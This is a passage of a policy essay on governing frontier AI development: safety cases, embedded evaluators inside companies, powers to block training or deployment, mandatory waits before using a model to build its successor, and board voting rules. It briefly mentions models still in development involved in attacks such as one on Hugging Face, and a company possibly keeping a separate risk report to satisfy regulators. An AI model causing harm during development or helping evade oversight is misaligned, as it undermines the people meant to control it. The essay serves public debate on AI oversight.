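She also wants a channel for staff who disagree, through which a representative could argue a case without revealing who raised it. The channel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. These are useful protections against seven members voting on one optimistic report, but they don't give the board a reliable way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

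### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before major training continues. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms, and Britain made them compulsory for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to argue that the installation is safe, which is sensible because it knows the installation best, and a regulator then looks for flaws in the argument.

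A safety case can also be completed as paperwork without identifying the real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the work was badly done and had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. An AGI project with a long run of harmless models might make the same assumption.

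Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that AI is ready for this method. Engineers understand how fuel pipes leak, but nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover also thinks blocking dangerous deployments would come too late, and compares it to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work less well than expected. And a company whose discoveries are easy to steal can create a danger without deploying anything.

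The last two objections apply mainly to a system that checks only deployments. A board that required a case before training, including evidence of good security, would largely answer them. The lack of an agreed method is harder to answer. A board could refuse every case it found unconvincing, but if no convincing case is possible yet, this would amount to a ban on models above some level. If that is the board's policy, it should say so openly, because a legislature might want to make that decision itself.

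### Evaluators inside the company

Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors in banks' offices, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They could notice a problem months before release. Internal access can also reveal things a board could not work out from public releases. In November 2026, for example, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

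Working inside a company also makes it harder to stay independent of it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. He found that staff were reluctant to challenge the banks and that some had become too deferential. Those supervisors had legal powers, whereas AI evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out.

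Evaluators may not see everything. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A dominant project would worry less about commercial competitors and more about spies. Evaluators would therefore need security clearances from the government, which could deny them to anyone it found inconvenient.

### Blocking and waiting

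In June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but he warned against heavy-handed powers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he modeled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft before it enters service. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his outline of 30 November would also let regulators block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.

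The summer's accidents help justify the wider power. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the models involved in attacks such as the one on Hugging Face were still in development or testing. Inspecting only the finished product, as in aviation, would have been too late to prevent the damage.

Amodei sets out five principles for legislation in what he calls an early outline. They include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a link between capability and safety. Under the last principle, an agency would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The outline gives no values for these thresholds, and setting them would be the hardest part of the agency's job.

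The speed limit needs less judgment. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Over the six generations that Häggström considered for Anthropic's own 14-day rule, these waits would total 360 to 540 days instead of 84. The real delay would be shorter, since the company could keep using its older models. OpenAI took about 60 days to understand its agents' behaviour in 2026, so a 60-day wait would leave little time for a slower investigation. An official with doubts would have to act before the wait ended, as with drugs before 1962.

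Safety work would be exempt from the wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar exemption, and Tech Trenches fairly objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Embedded evaluators could check doubtful cases, as long as someone else made the final decision.

Several critics think the whole outline is too weak. In Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says nothing in the outline would prevent progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic will support them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That condition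 would defeat the purpose of approval before training, because the harm from an unfinished model is rarely imminent. Mowshowitz likes the required risk reports but worries that a company could write one version to satisfy the law and keep another for its real decisions.

### The price of a wrong refusal

Drug approval also shows how a strict default can do harm. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He thought patients had lost more from missing or delayed drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists have questioned how much of the fall the law caused, since drug development was slowing in other countries too. If Peltzman was right, fear of blame may have made drug officials too cautious, and it might do the same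 to an AGI board.

A refusal can also help a rival. WPXI reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If a Chinese developer kept going at full speed, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that he wants to slow China as well by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, remote access to data centres, and the theft or distillation of American models. These measures might preserve much of the lead but could also make it harder to agree on joint limits with China.

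The voting example shows roughly how much a rival should matter. Suppose that wrongly refusing a safe step also gave a rival an advantage, which doubled the project's loss from 100 to 200. The harm at which the board should require a fifth vote would then rise from 3,600 to 7,200. A rival would therefore be a reason to accept a simple majority in some borderline cases, but not when the possible harm was far above 7,200. A dominant project would also have less to fear from a short delay, because by definition it has a long lead.

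Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed going much further than board approval, with a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and a pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Under the ban, no board could approve an exception, even for a system that turned out to be safe. The ban would suit someone who thought no test could be trusted at that level of ability, because a board is useful only if its members can tell safe systems from dangerous ones at least some of the time.

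A legislature could set different voting rules for different decisions, letting a majority approve a limited internal trial but requiring six votes to publish a model's weights. For the most serious decisions, it could also require the consent of elected officials or their appointees, much as the Fed needs the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending. Any single member could be allowed to stop a training run for two weeks, or longer if a majority renewed the stop. A member who had seen something alarming could then act without first persuading three colleagues, and a captured or stubborn member could delay the project but not block it indefinitely.
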